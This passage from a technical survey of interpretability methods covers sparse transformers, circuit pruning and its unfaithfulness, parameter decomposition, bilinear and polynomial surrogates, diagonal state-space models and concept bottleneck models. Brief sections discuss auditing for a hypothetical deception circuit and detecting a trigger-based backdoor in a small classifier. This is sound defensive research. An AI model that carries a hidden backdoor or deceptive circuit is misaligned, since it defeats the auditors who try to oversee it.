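The description of the bracket circuit is also less complete than that of the quote circuit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that the team removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate, a step that can hide superposition if used carelessly. The team could give only a partial account of a third circuit, which tracks the type of a variable. Each of the three circuits took about a day of a researcher's time.

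### Tying a sparse model to a dense one

Because dense models need much less compute, the OpenAI team also tried using a sparse model as a surrogate for an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder that maps them back.

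Training adds three terms to the sparse model's ordinary prediction loss. The first penalises translation errors in both directions. The second uses a hybrid that runs the dense model up to some block, translates its activations, and runs the sparse model from there. It measures the KL divergence of the hybrid's predictions from the dense model's. The third does the same for hybrids that start in the sparse model and finish in the dense one. A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign each block to one model or the other. Ideally, training would use all of them, but the team used only hybrids that switch models once.

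Bridges therefore check the surrogate at many internal points, as Olah recommended. They also let researchers test an explanation by changing one channel in the sparse model and making the corresponding change in the dense one:

change in dense activations = s × (new value − old value) × bridge direction

Here s is a strength between 0 and 1, and the bridge direction is the one that the decoder assigns to that channel.

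The team tried this on two channels of four-layer sparse models tied to the same dense model. One channel represents the type of quotation mark. When they gave the models a double-quoted string and moved the channel towards its value for a single-quoted one, the dense model's probability of writing a single quote rose steeply. The other channel is strongly negative on lines that should end in a colon, such as those that begin with "while". Moving it towards its value for "while True" on a line ending in "return True" made the dense model more likely to write a colon, though the effect was smaller.

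These very preliminary results, from two channels the team chose by hand, show that the translated directions affect the dense model's output as expected, but not that the dense model works out the type of quotation mark by the same steps as the sparse one. The team also found that sparse and dense models have trouble with largely the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starting points, but this too is evidence only about outputs.

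### Pruned circuits that misrepresent the model

In practice, people read a sparse model through a circuit pruned from it. That circuit is a surrogate, which sparse models were supposed to make unnecessary, and it may not be faithful to the model. In 2026, Jacob Drori repeated the experiments with models trained on simple English stories and found several ways in which a pruned circuit can be unfaithful.

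He reproduced much of the main result. On two of his three tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On the third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only some sparse models did.

Drori then gave the pruning algorithm a nonsense task. The original task was to predict "he" or "she" after a clause about a named person. In the nonsense version, the right word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes. With so many nodes to choose from, the search can evidently assemble a circuit for behaviour the model doesn't have.

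Some nodes also had different functions before and after pruning. One node in a pruned circuit distinguished questions from statements, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict which kind of sentence it was. In another case, an attention head in the full model attended to a person's name earlier in the text. The pruned circuit had lost the parts that direct attention, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit worked only because the remaining nodes barely activated on anything except names.

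The most worrying failures appeared on new inputs. In one task, the model reads a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and has to continue with "him", to match the first name. Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. On those sentences, a circuit can succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's, but the second rule fails when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced a circuit that was almost always wrong on same-gender sentences.

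Normalisation explains part of the problem. Removing nodes makes the residual stream smaller, and the model's last normalisation step scales up whatever is left, so a few weak nodes can have a large effect. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, circuits became much larger. They generalised better in his larger model but worse in a smaller one.

These findings are evidence against the pruning algorithm, but they are only weak evidence about sparse training, which may well untangle a model even if pruning then extracts the wrong circuit. However, the figure of 16 times smaller circuits also comes from pruning, and it is unclear how much of that advantage would remain under a stricter method. Drori's circuits may also be worse than OpenAI's, because he replaced removed nodes with zero instead of their averages. He chose zeros because they gave smaller circuits. He later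 thought that averages might have been more faithful, though they would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun.

### Testing circuits against random and adversarial removals

Pruning normally tests a circuit in only one situation, with everything else removed. If two parts outside the circuit push the output in opposite directions, removing both may leave it unchanged, even though removing either alone would change it. A search for small circuits can therefore leave out both parts to make the circuit smaller. One remedy is to remove different subsets of the outside parts, chosen at random or by an adversary, and require the circuit to keep working.

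Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on their small language model, using the pieces of its weight matrices as nodes. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They pruned twice, once removing everything outside the circuit and once using random and adversarial removals.

| Circuit | Probability of "her", all other pieces removed | Others partly removed at random | Others removed by an adversary |
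|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pieces | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 pieces | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The 6-piece circuit outperforms the full model, which is suspicious. It raises the probability of "her" but does not suppress the pathways that favour other words, so it works only when those pathways are absent. Pruning with random removals alone produced a 14-piece circuit that failed just as badly against the adversary.

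The small circuit is partly right. Some of its pieces carry information about the princess's gender to the next position, and others detect the verb and favour a pronoun. These are also the strongest pathways in the larger circuit, and the 6 pieces still predict "her" if "lady" replaces "princess". But a safety researcher who relied on the small circuit would miss most of what could change the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues think this casts doubt on most existing methods for finding circuits, since few of them use an adversary.

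Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring enough robustness to cover the removals that people are likely to make. They don't ask for complete robustness, because a sufficiently strong adversary can exploit faint noise in parts that hardly matter.

Backup pathways cause a related problem. Korznikov and colleagues used 16 prompts to look for 20-neuron circuits in their sparse model of children's stories. On their own, 14 circuits reproduced the model's prediction almost fully. But removing the circuit from the model cut the probability of the predicted word to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. In some of the others, different neurons seem to have supported the same word.

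### Reading one weight at a time

Pruning starts from a chosen task, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether people can understand a single weight across all the text a model normally handles. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs, each meant to identify where the weight matters. One program flags the words "import" and "from".

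To score a program, they remove the weight everywhere and then restore it only at the positions the program flags. Suppose removing the weight raises the average loss by 0.0010 nats, and restoring it at the flagged positions undoes 0.0009 of the increase. The program's recovery is then 0.9. Restoring the weight only at the other positions should undo very little of the increase. If it undoes 0.0001, the inverse score is 0.1. The final score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, here 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if its best program scores at least 0.75 and flags no more than half of positions.

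The table gives the share of nonzero weights in the MLP layers that passed.

| Model | Same text used to write the program | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison, since they have the same design and training text. The gap between them is large, but part of it may be because single weights in dense models have smaller effects, which are harder to measure reliably. In their summary, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim put the interpretable share in sparse models at 12% to 31%, which is higher than the share under their strictest test.

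Even in OpenAI's model, 85% of nonzero weights fail that test. Some may have roles the programs can't express, since the programs mostly check one or two neighbouring tokens and can't easily detect, for instance, whether a phrase refers to a person. A weight that passes isn't fully understood either, because the program specifies when the weight matters but not what it does.

### Interference weights

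In a dense model, a large weight between two readable units may have no useful function. Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) studies this in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. The paper fits a transcoder to the model's MLP block and calculates virtual weights, each of which gives the direct effect of one readable unit on another through the residual stream.

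Virtual weights greatly outnumber the model's actual parameters. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream with 256 coordinates, so storing a vector for each input token and each output token takes about 2.1 million numbers. But every input token has a direct effect on the score of every output token, and these effects alone make up about 16.8 million virtual weights. Adding the connections that involve positions, attention and transcoder features brings the total to about 331 million.

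Because so many virtual weights depend on so few parameters, the model can't set them independently, and some come out large by accident. To complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other pathways outweigh it, so it does little damage, but someone who interpreted the model by looking for its largest weights would mistake it for something the model had learned. The researchers call such useless or harmful connections interference weights.

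Each virtual weight was scored by how much removing it would change the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss much more.

Keeping 15% of the 331 million virtual weights still leaves about 50 million, 17 times as many numbers as the original model contains. Cutting to 1%, roughly the size of the original, seriously damaged performance. A better way of scoring the weights probably wouldn't allow much deeper cuts, because nearly half of those in a random sample reduced the loss on average. More encouragingly, about 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total benefit, but removing many weights together could do more harm than you would expect from this figure. Transformer Circuits Thread concludes that a sparse description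 probably needs different units, since the same model can be dense in one set of units and sparse in another.

### Splitting existing weights into simpler parts

Parameter decomposition searches for such units in the weights of a finished model, so it doesn't require retraining. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece uvᵀ takes the dot product of the incoming activation with v and outputs u scaled by the result. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Δ is what remains of the matrix after subtracting all the pieces, and training keeps it small.

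The second network mentioned earlier gives each piece an importance g, from 0 to 1, at each token. During training, every piece runs at a strength between g and 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays fully on, while one with importance 0 can have any strength. The method chooses these strengths at random and adversarially, and minimises the KL divergence between the altered model and the original. Other penalties keep most importances near zero and discourage pieces that matter too often. The variable strengths also make overly narrow pieces interfere with one another, so the method can't simply memorise its training examples.

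In the latest version of their method, from 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed attention layers as well as MLPs, which earlier methods had struggled to do. Many language models have attention heads that mostly look at the previous token. In the model they decomposed, one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix produce much of that behaviour across several heads at once, so studying one head at a time would show only part of it.

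Because the pieces are parts of the model's weights, a researcher can edit them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues changed one piece's output so that the model would complete emoticons such as ":)" as ":o". The edit worked, but standard fine-tuning with 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. Fine-tuning with only 10 examples had fewer side effects than the edit near the emoticons but more on other text. The researchers chose this task because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to emoticons, so most other edits would probably be harder.

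Bushnaq and colleagues believe the method is more or less ready for models that people care about, though the largest model they have decomposed with it has 67 million parameters. Their circuits are also incomplete explanations, because they show how strongly one piece influences another on a given prompt but not the function that connects them. No one could therefore run the circuit without the original model.

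The method separates pieces by finding inputs on which they aren't needed. One reader worried that it could therefore miss a circuit that drives deception, since such a circuit might be active on a large share of tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that the method can find circuits that are active this often, as the two previous-token pieces are active on over 96% of tokens. They said it would have trouble if many circuits in the same layer were all in use on every token. In theory it should separate circuits that are active often but not always, though they don't know whether it can yet do so in practice.

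## Diagonal and low-rank forms

Parameter decomposition finds simple pieces of a weight matrix by training, but for some layers the pieces can be computed directly with linear algebra. A matrix that mixes many coordinates can become diagonal in a different basis (a different set of axes for the same vectors), so that it scales each new coordinate independently. Changing the basis loses nothing because the change can be reversed. The losses come from designing the network so that its layers allow this, dropping small components to shorten the description, or requiring several matrices to be diagonal in the same basis.

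Consider a layer that multiplies two inputs, y = x₁x₂. In matrix form, y = xᵀQx, where the interaction matrix Q has 0 in both diagonal places and ½ in the other two. Its eigenvectors, the directions that Q stretches or flips without turning, are (1, 1)/√2 with eigenvalue +0.5 and (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalue −0.5. Using them as axes gives

y = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4

The product x₁x₂ can be written as a difference of two squares, (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4. Keeping only the first square is exact when x₁ = x₂, but at (1, −1) it gives 0 when the true value is −1.

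How bad the truncation looks depends on the data. Suppose both inputs are standard normal. If their correlation is 0.9, the truncated form has an FVU of about 0.004, which seems almost perfect, but the FVU rises to 0.75 if they are independent.

### Bilinear layers

An ordinary MLP block can't be rewritten this way, because ReLU or a similar function sits between its two tables of weights. Many current models use a gated block instead, which computes two sets of numbers from the input, passes one set through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the two sets entry by entry. A bilinear layer leaves out the nonlinear function:

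g(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

Here W, V and P are weight matrices and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Every output is a weighted sum of products of two inputs, so it has an interaction matrix like the one above. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use this to write the layer's output in any chosen direction as

λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

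where the v's are the eigenvectors for that direction and the λ's their eigenvalues. With all the terms included, the formula is exact.

The bilinear architecture seems to reduce performance only slightly. Pearce and colleagues trained language models with about 30 million parameters on children's stories. After the same number of passes through the data, the bilinear model had a loss of 1.337 nats, against 1.321 for a model with SwiGLU, a common gated block. The SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer passes, but each pass took longer. With equal training time, its loss was 1.336, almost the same as the bilinear model's 1.337. A faster implementation of SwiGLU could restore its advantage, and children's stories are an easy test. Even so, 6% is much less than the extra compute required by the sparse designs in earlier sections.

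Developers can also convert a trained model. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the nonlinear function from TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while training it on 400 million more tokens. The converted model's final loss was about 0.05 nats higher than that of a copy given the same extra training without the change. They compared only losses, so it is unclear how closely the converted model's outputs or intermediate steps match the original's.

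Eigenvectors can reveal flaws without test data. In classifiers of handwritten digits trained without added noise, some eigenvectors put weight on pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely appear. Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to build masks covering only those pixels, and the model misclassified images with the masks added.

Pearce and colleagues also tried another researcher's puzzle, which was to work out the secret rule an image classifier had learned. Earlier solvers had needed several methods and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and found the rule from its one large eigenvalue: the image had to resemble a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. But their method doesn't work on the original classifier, and the bilinear network may apply the rule by different steps.

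### Choosing which components to drop

A layer has as many eigenvectors per output as it has inputs, so a readable account has to leave most of them out. For handwritten digits, keeping a handful per digit is enough to hold accuracy within about 0.01%. Language is harder to simplify this way. In a small language model, Pearce and colleagues found a circuit that detects phrases such as "not bad" and makes positive words more likely. It works much like y = x₁x₂, with negation and sentiment as the two inputs, and the two eigenvalues that stand out are +0.62 and −0.66. Sentiment alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. A surrogate that kept only the positive one would also respond to "bad", though more weakly than to "not bad".

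With both eigenvectors, the approximation had a correlation of 0.76 with the true feature, so it explained about 58% of the variance. Pearce and colleagues picked this example by hand, but in three language models, two-eigenvector approximations of most features had correlations above 0.75. These figures cover only inputs where the feature was active, so they don't reflect cases where the approximation activates but the feature doesn't.

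The output features came from SAEs, and the results depended heavily on how long the SAEs had trained. Training an SAE 16 times longer lowered its reconstruction error only from 0.17 to 0.15 but raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59.

A component's size is also a poor guide to whether it matters. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split the weight matrices of GPT-2 small into singular directions, each of which reads one pattern from the input and writes another to the output. For each of three tasks, they trained a mask to retain as few directions as possible while keeping predictions close to the original model's. Most of the dropped directions carried activations from an altered prompt instead of the real one.

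| Task | Directions dropped | KL from the original (nats) | Exact match | Accuracy: original, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name who receives an object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 77% | 79%, 70% |
| Continue with a larger number | 95.2% | 0.23 | 33% | not given |
| Choose "he" or "she" | 96.8% | 0.13 | 86% | 77%, 75% |

The masks gave much lower KL than keeping the largest directions. Ahmad and colleagues describe the masked models as highly faithful, which is generous for an exact match of 33%, although many different numbers can be correct in that task. Each mask also applies to only one task, and a direction that the model barely uses for pronouns may be essential for something else.

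### Stacking bilinear layers

Later layers determine which directions matter, so simplifying all the layers together would be better. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) does this for χ-nets, which are stacks of bilinear layers with a constant added to the input. A χ-net with L layers computes a polynomial of degree up to 2ᴸ, and its weights define one very large table of coefficients, or tensor. The paper's procedure simplifies this tensor without writing it out.

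The first step, orthogonalisation, works forward from the input. It splits each layer's weights into a part with perpendicular rows of length 1 and a remainder, then multiplies the remainder into the next layer. The second step, diagonalisation, works back from the output. It calculates how much each hidden direction contributes to the network's overall coefficients and uses the eigenvectors of the result as new axes. Neither step changes what the network computes. The last step, truncation, drops the axes that contribute least.

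Dooms and colleagues tested χ-nets on photographs of house numbers. Their results show a gap in accuracy between χ-nets and ordinary ReLU networks at every depth, although the researchers describe the two as equally accurate.

| Layers | χ-net | ReLU network | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 1.5 |

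A χ-net needs four layers to match a ReLU network with two. When data is limited, more training may not close the gap, because extra passes through the data helped ReLU networks but sometimes did not help χ-nets.

Truncation itself reduced accuracy very little. In the three-layer model, Dooms and colleagues removed about 70% of the hidden dimensions with no loss of accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. Simplifying each layer separately would have missed most of this reduction. At the input to the first bilinear layer, the effective number of dimensions was 83 when they analysed the layer alone and 2.1 when they took the rest of the network into account. The first two layers were almost linear.

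Accuracy alone can't establish that the truncated network still behaves like the original. Dooms and colleagues do prove a bound, but on the coefficients. If the truncation at each layer loses at most

ε² / (2^(L+1) − 1)

of the squared size of that layer's table of contributions, the truncated network's coefficients differ from the original's by at most a fraction ε of their total size. For three layers and ε = 0.1, each layer may lose about 0.07%.

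The bound doesn't yet limit the loss, and the paper leaves that to future work. A three-layer χ-net can have terms of degree 8, and doubling an input multiplies those terms by 256, so a small error in the coefficients can become a large error on an unusual input. The measured loss also dipped unexpectedly after about 90% of the dimensions had been removed. The paper suggests, but doesn't confirm, that the last dimensions removed held accidental patterns from the training data. If so, the truncated network lacks flaws that an auditor of the original would want to find.

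Memory grows with the cube of the width, so larger models would need far more of it. At a width of 4,096, the table for one layer would have about 69 billion entries.

### Approximating ordinary layers with polynomials

Most existing models aren't bilinear, but one can fit a polynomial surrogate to an ordinary layer. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive formulas for the polynomial with the smallest average squared error, assuming that the inputs follow a normal distribution. The formulas use the layer's weights and the mean and covariance of its inputs, so they need no individual examples. The best quadratic for a single ReLU whose input has mean 0 and variance 1 is approximately

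ReLU(x) ≈ 0.20 + 0.50x + 0.20x²

The quadratic explains about 97% of the variance, but at x = −5 it gives 2.7 when the true value is 0. Inputs like this are extremely rare under the assumed distribution, so they hardly affect the average.

Belrose and Rigg's quadratics explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs of a network with one hidden layer trained on handwritten digits. They measured this on artificial data designed to resemble the digits. Even for these small images, the full formula for such data was too computationally demanding, so they started from a simpler solution and finished the fit by training.

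They also tested whether the surrogate identifies what the original network relies on. Their linear approximation depends on ten directions in the 784-dimensional pixel space. Removing four of these from the test images cut the original network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it to chance, although people could still read the digits. The surrogate therefore predicted how removing these directions would affect the original, but it could still be wrong about other unusual inputs.

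A polynomial fitted this way can't memorise a repeated input the way Olah's toy transcoder did, because the fit doesn't use individual examples. For the same reason, it may miss a behaviour that only a few rare inputs trigger. Belrose and Rigg consider quadratics the practical limit. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 neurons, a quadratic surrogate would need about 275 billion numbers, and a cubic one 4,096 times as many.

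### Comparing networks by their coefficients

When two networks are both polynomials, one can compare their coefficients instead of testing them on examples. In May 2026, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, proposed tensor similarity, which works like a cosine between two functions f and g:

similarity = average of f·g / √(average of f² × average of g²)

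The averages run over all inputs from a normal distribution, but one can calculate them exactly from the weights. For y = x₁x₂ and its truncated form (x₁ + x₂)²/4, the similarity is 0.58. A similarity of 1 guarantees that the two networks compute the same function on every input, up to a positive scaling factor. Testing a finite set of inputs cannot establish this for networks in general.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. They trained a small classifier of house numbers, then continued training with some images that had a black diamond in the corner and were labelled 9. The model classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9, while its accuracy on normal images stayed high. To see how well each measure separated the models saved before the diamond was introduced from those saved after, they took the average similarity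 within each group and subtracted the average similarity between groups.

| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Testing on the diamond images worked best, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity detected the change without that knowledge and traced it to the right output. However, it needed models from before the backdoor for comparison, which an auditor may not have, and it shows only that something changed, not whether the change is harmful. The guarantee also applies only to a score of exactly 1. At 0.99, about 2% of the mean squared output is unaccounted for, which could include a rare harmful behaviour.

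In deeper networks, a low score is harder to interpret. The full comparison takes too much computation, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare networks layer by layer. If one network computes (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) and another computes (x₁x₃)(x₂x₄), their outputs are always identical, but the layer-by-layer score is 0 because their first layers have nothing in common. The score could therefore be useful for checking mechanistic fidelity, but a low score is not reliable evidence that two networks behave differently.

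The measure works only for networks built entirely from multiplications and additions. The largest example in the paper is a two-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters, which has a modified form of attention and no MLP blocks.

### One basis for several matrices

So far, each output has had its own basis. A reader would prefer one set of axes for the whole layer, but there may be none that makes every output diagonal. Suppose a layer computes both x₁x₂ and x₁² − x₂². The first is diagonal along the axes u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Along those axes the second equals 2uv, which has no diagonal part, so keeping only the diagonal terms would discard it entirely.

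Two symmetric matrices can share perpendicular axes only if they commute, meaning that multiplying them in either order gives the same result. In Pearce and colleagues' models, eigenvectors for different outputs overlap. One could drop the requirement that the axes be perpendicular and look for the shortest sum of simple terms that describes all the outputs at once. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* that even finding how many terms such a sum needs is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely. If the number of terms is fixed at two or more, a best approximation may not exist.

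The same restriction limits state-space models, an alternative to transformers that reads text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size state:

h_t = A(x_t) h_(t−1) + b(x_t)

Here h_t is the state after token t, and the matrix A and vector b can depend on the current token. In many of these models A is diagonal, so each coordinate of the state evolves on its own. Developers adopted this form mainly for efficiency, though it also seems convenient for someone trying to interpret the model. Combining two steps takes 262,144 multiplications with general 64-by-64 matrices and 64 with diagonal ones. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) traces the diagonal versions to attempts to simplify an earlier model, S4.

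If A is the same at every step, making it diagonal usually loses little fidelity, because most matrices are diagonal in some basis once complex numbers are allowed. When A depends on the token, the diagonal form requires all its possible values to be diagonal in the same basis, so they all commute.

### Keeping track of swaps

In many tasks, the order of operations affects the result. For example, starting from a, b, c, swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives b, c, a, while making the same swaps in the opposite order gives c, a, b. A model that only multiplies its state by diagonal matrices can register which swaps occurred but not their order.

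The added term b(x_t) complicates this, because doubling a number and then adding 1 is not the same as adding 1 and then doubling. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) proves that the term doesn't help. At finite precision, coordinates that shrink, grow or drift can't track swaps over arbitrarily long sequences. The remaining coordinates rotate in the complex plane. If different tokens rotate a coordinate around different points, some sequence of tokens makes it drift without limit. All the rotations of each remaining coordinate must therefore share a centre, so they commute.

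A single diagonal layer can track a group (a set of reversible operations that can be combined) only if the order of the operations never matters. Two layers can track the reorderings of three objects, where order does matter. The first layer records whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even. The second records how far the objects have rotated through the three positions, counting forwards or backwards depending on the first. In general, k layers can track a group exactly when it splits into a chain of k stages, in each of which order doesn't matter. Reorderings of four objects need three layers, and no number of diagonal layers is enough for five objects.

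Training often fails to find solutions that a model can represent. Shakerinava and colleagues trained one- and two-layer models on sequences of up to 60 operations and tested them on longer ones. On reorderings of three objects, no diagonal model reached 90% accuracy at length 100 or beyond, although some of the two-layer models could represent the solution. An ordinary recurrent network, whose update is nonlinear, succeeded up to length 1,000. When the researchers started a diagonal model close to the known solution, it learned the task and worked on sequences at least four times longer than those in training. Mamba, a diagonal model designed for language, failed even to track whether a count was odd or even, because its diagonal entries are always positive and so can't flip a sign.

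The theorem concerns only exact tracking of reversible operations over sequences of any length. Many applications need only moderate lengths, and real tasks also involve resets, which diagonal layers can handle. Transformers have trouble with state tracking too, so a diagonal model isn't necessarily worse than the models it would replace. Relaxing the diagonal constraint slightly could also recover much of the lost ability. Shakerinava and colleagues note that letting coordinates mix in pairs would, in principle, allow these models to track groups that no stack of diagonal layers can.

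## Routing decisions through named concepts

Making weights sparse or diagonal simplifies a network's calculations, but people still have to work out what its parts represent. The developers of a concept bottleneck model decide this in advance. They list concepts an expert would recognise, label the training data with them, and train the network to predict the concepts from the input and then the answer from the concepts.

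### Concepts first, then the answer

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to convert an ordinary neural network into a concept bottleneck model. They resized one layer to have one unit per concept. The layers up to and including that one, g, turn an input x into concept scores, and the remaining layers, f, turn the scores into an answer, f(g(x)).

Each training example comes with true concept values c and a correct answer y. Let L_C be the error in the concepts and L_Y the error in the answer. Independent training fits the two halves separately:

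g minimises L_C(g(x), c), and f minimises L_Y(f(c), y)

Here f learns from true concept values, although in use it will receive predicted ones. Sequential training fits g in the same way and then trains f on g's predictions, so f minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y). Joint training adjusts both halves at once to minimise

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)

where λ sets how much errors in the concepts count. At λ = 0, the result is an ordinary network.

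Koh and colleagues tested these methods on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour, and on knee X-rays, with ten clinical signs such as bone spurs. The knee models predict arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3, and the table gives their root-mean-square error.

| Training | Birds: wrong species | Knees: typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
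| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| No concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points on the bird task and did not hurt performance on the knee task. The bird concepts were in principle enough to identify the species, because the researchers gave every bird of a species the same attribute values. The lost accuracy therefore came from mistakes in predicting or combining the concepts, not from missing concepts.

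A bottleneck also lets people correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that score and let f recompute the severity. Koh and colleagues simulated this by substituting true values for the predicted concepts. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best with all ten corrected, because its second half was trained on true values. But one joint model, trained with a small λ, got slightly worse when given the correct concepts.

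### Information hidden in the scores

A correct concept can make a prediction worse if the score contains more than the concept. Suppose a model has to tell gulls from terns, and "has wings" is one of its concepts. Both birds have wings, but the model gives gulls a score of 0.91 and terns 0.97. The last layer could use the difference by calculating

log-odds of tern = 100 × (score − 0.94)

The model then gives a gull a 5% chance of being a tern, and a tern a 95% chance. Both wing scores are correct, so a test of concept accuracy would show no error. But if someone sees that the gull has wings and sets its wing score to 1, the log-odds rise to 6, and the model gives the gull a 99.8% chance of being a tern.

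This is leakage, in which a readable channel carries information other than what its label says. Joint training encourages it because adjusting g to put useful information in the decimals reduces the error in the answer. Sequential training doesn't adjust g to reduce that error, but f can still use any differences already in the decimals. Independent training never gives f decimals, so f can't learn to use them.

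*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested models that had only one concept. Those trained independently or sequentially predicted the answer about as well as a model given the concept's true value, which is all that one concept should allow. Jointly trained models behaved differently, which the paper attributes to joint training encouraging them to learn the answer before the concept layer.

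### Binary concepts, embeddings and side channels

The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the last layer. Gulls and terns then both score 1 for wings, and the model has to tell them apart some other way. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes this as preventing leakage but reducing accuracy. A softer version treats each score as a probability, draws several random sets of 0s and 1s, and averages the answers. Moving the wing score from 0.91 to 0.97 then changes the expected probability of any answer by at most 0.06.

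Concept embeddings go the other way and give each concept more room. For every concept, the network computes two vectors from the input, one for "present" and one for "absent", and blends them:

concept vector = score × present vector + (1 − score) × absent vector

A correction sets the score to 1 or 0, which selects one of the vectors but keeps any other information that vector contains about the image. Developers also make random corrections during training so that the last layer learns to respond to them. These models are usually about as accurate as ordinary networks and improve when people correct them, but a vector can leak far more information than a single number can.

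A side channel is a deliberate, unlabelled route around the concepts, such as a few hundred extra units that also feed into the last layer. It recovers accuracy lost when the list of concepts is incomplete. Koh and colleagues warned that it also makes correcting a concept less reliable, because the side channel may contain its own uncorrected version of that concept.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model relies on its side channel. They run the model normally, then again with the side channel's values drawn from a distribution that doesn't depend on the input. The score is the share of inputs on which the two answers agree. Several designs trained for accuracy alone scored low, even on adding two handwritten digits, where the concepts were sufficient for the task and the last layer was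 flexible enough to use them.

Training can also penalise disagreement between the two runs. In a model that judged from photographs whether celebrities were young, this penalty lowered accuracy slightly, from 84.94% to 84.75%. The largest weights in the model's last layer shifted from unlabelled units to concepts such as grey hair.

A model may use a side channel heavily even when no concepts are missing. For example, the answer might be "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. A linear last layer can't compute this from the concepts, so training may put "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first" into the side channel. A simple last layer, which seems easier to read, can therefore make the model depend more on unreadable units.

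Like top-token agreement, the score misses changes in the model's confidence. It also assumes that the concept scores themselves don't leak, so the gull and tern model, which has no side channel, would score 100%.

### Measuring what the concepts contain

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual design doesn't restrict the information each unit carries. Training requires a unit to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information. In the worst case, a unit could encode the whole input and still meet the requirement.

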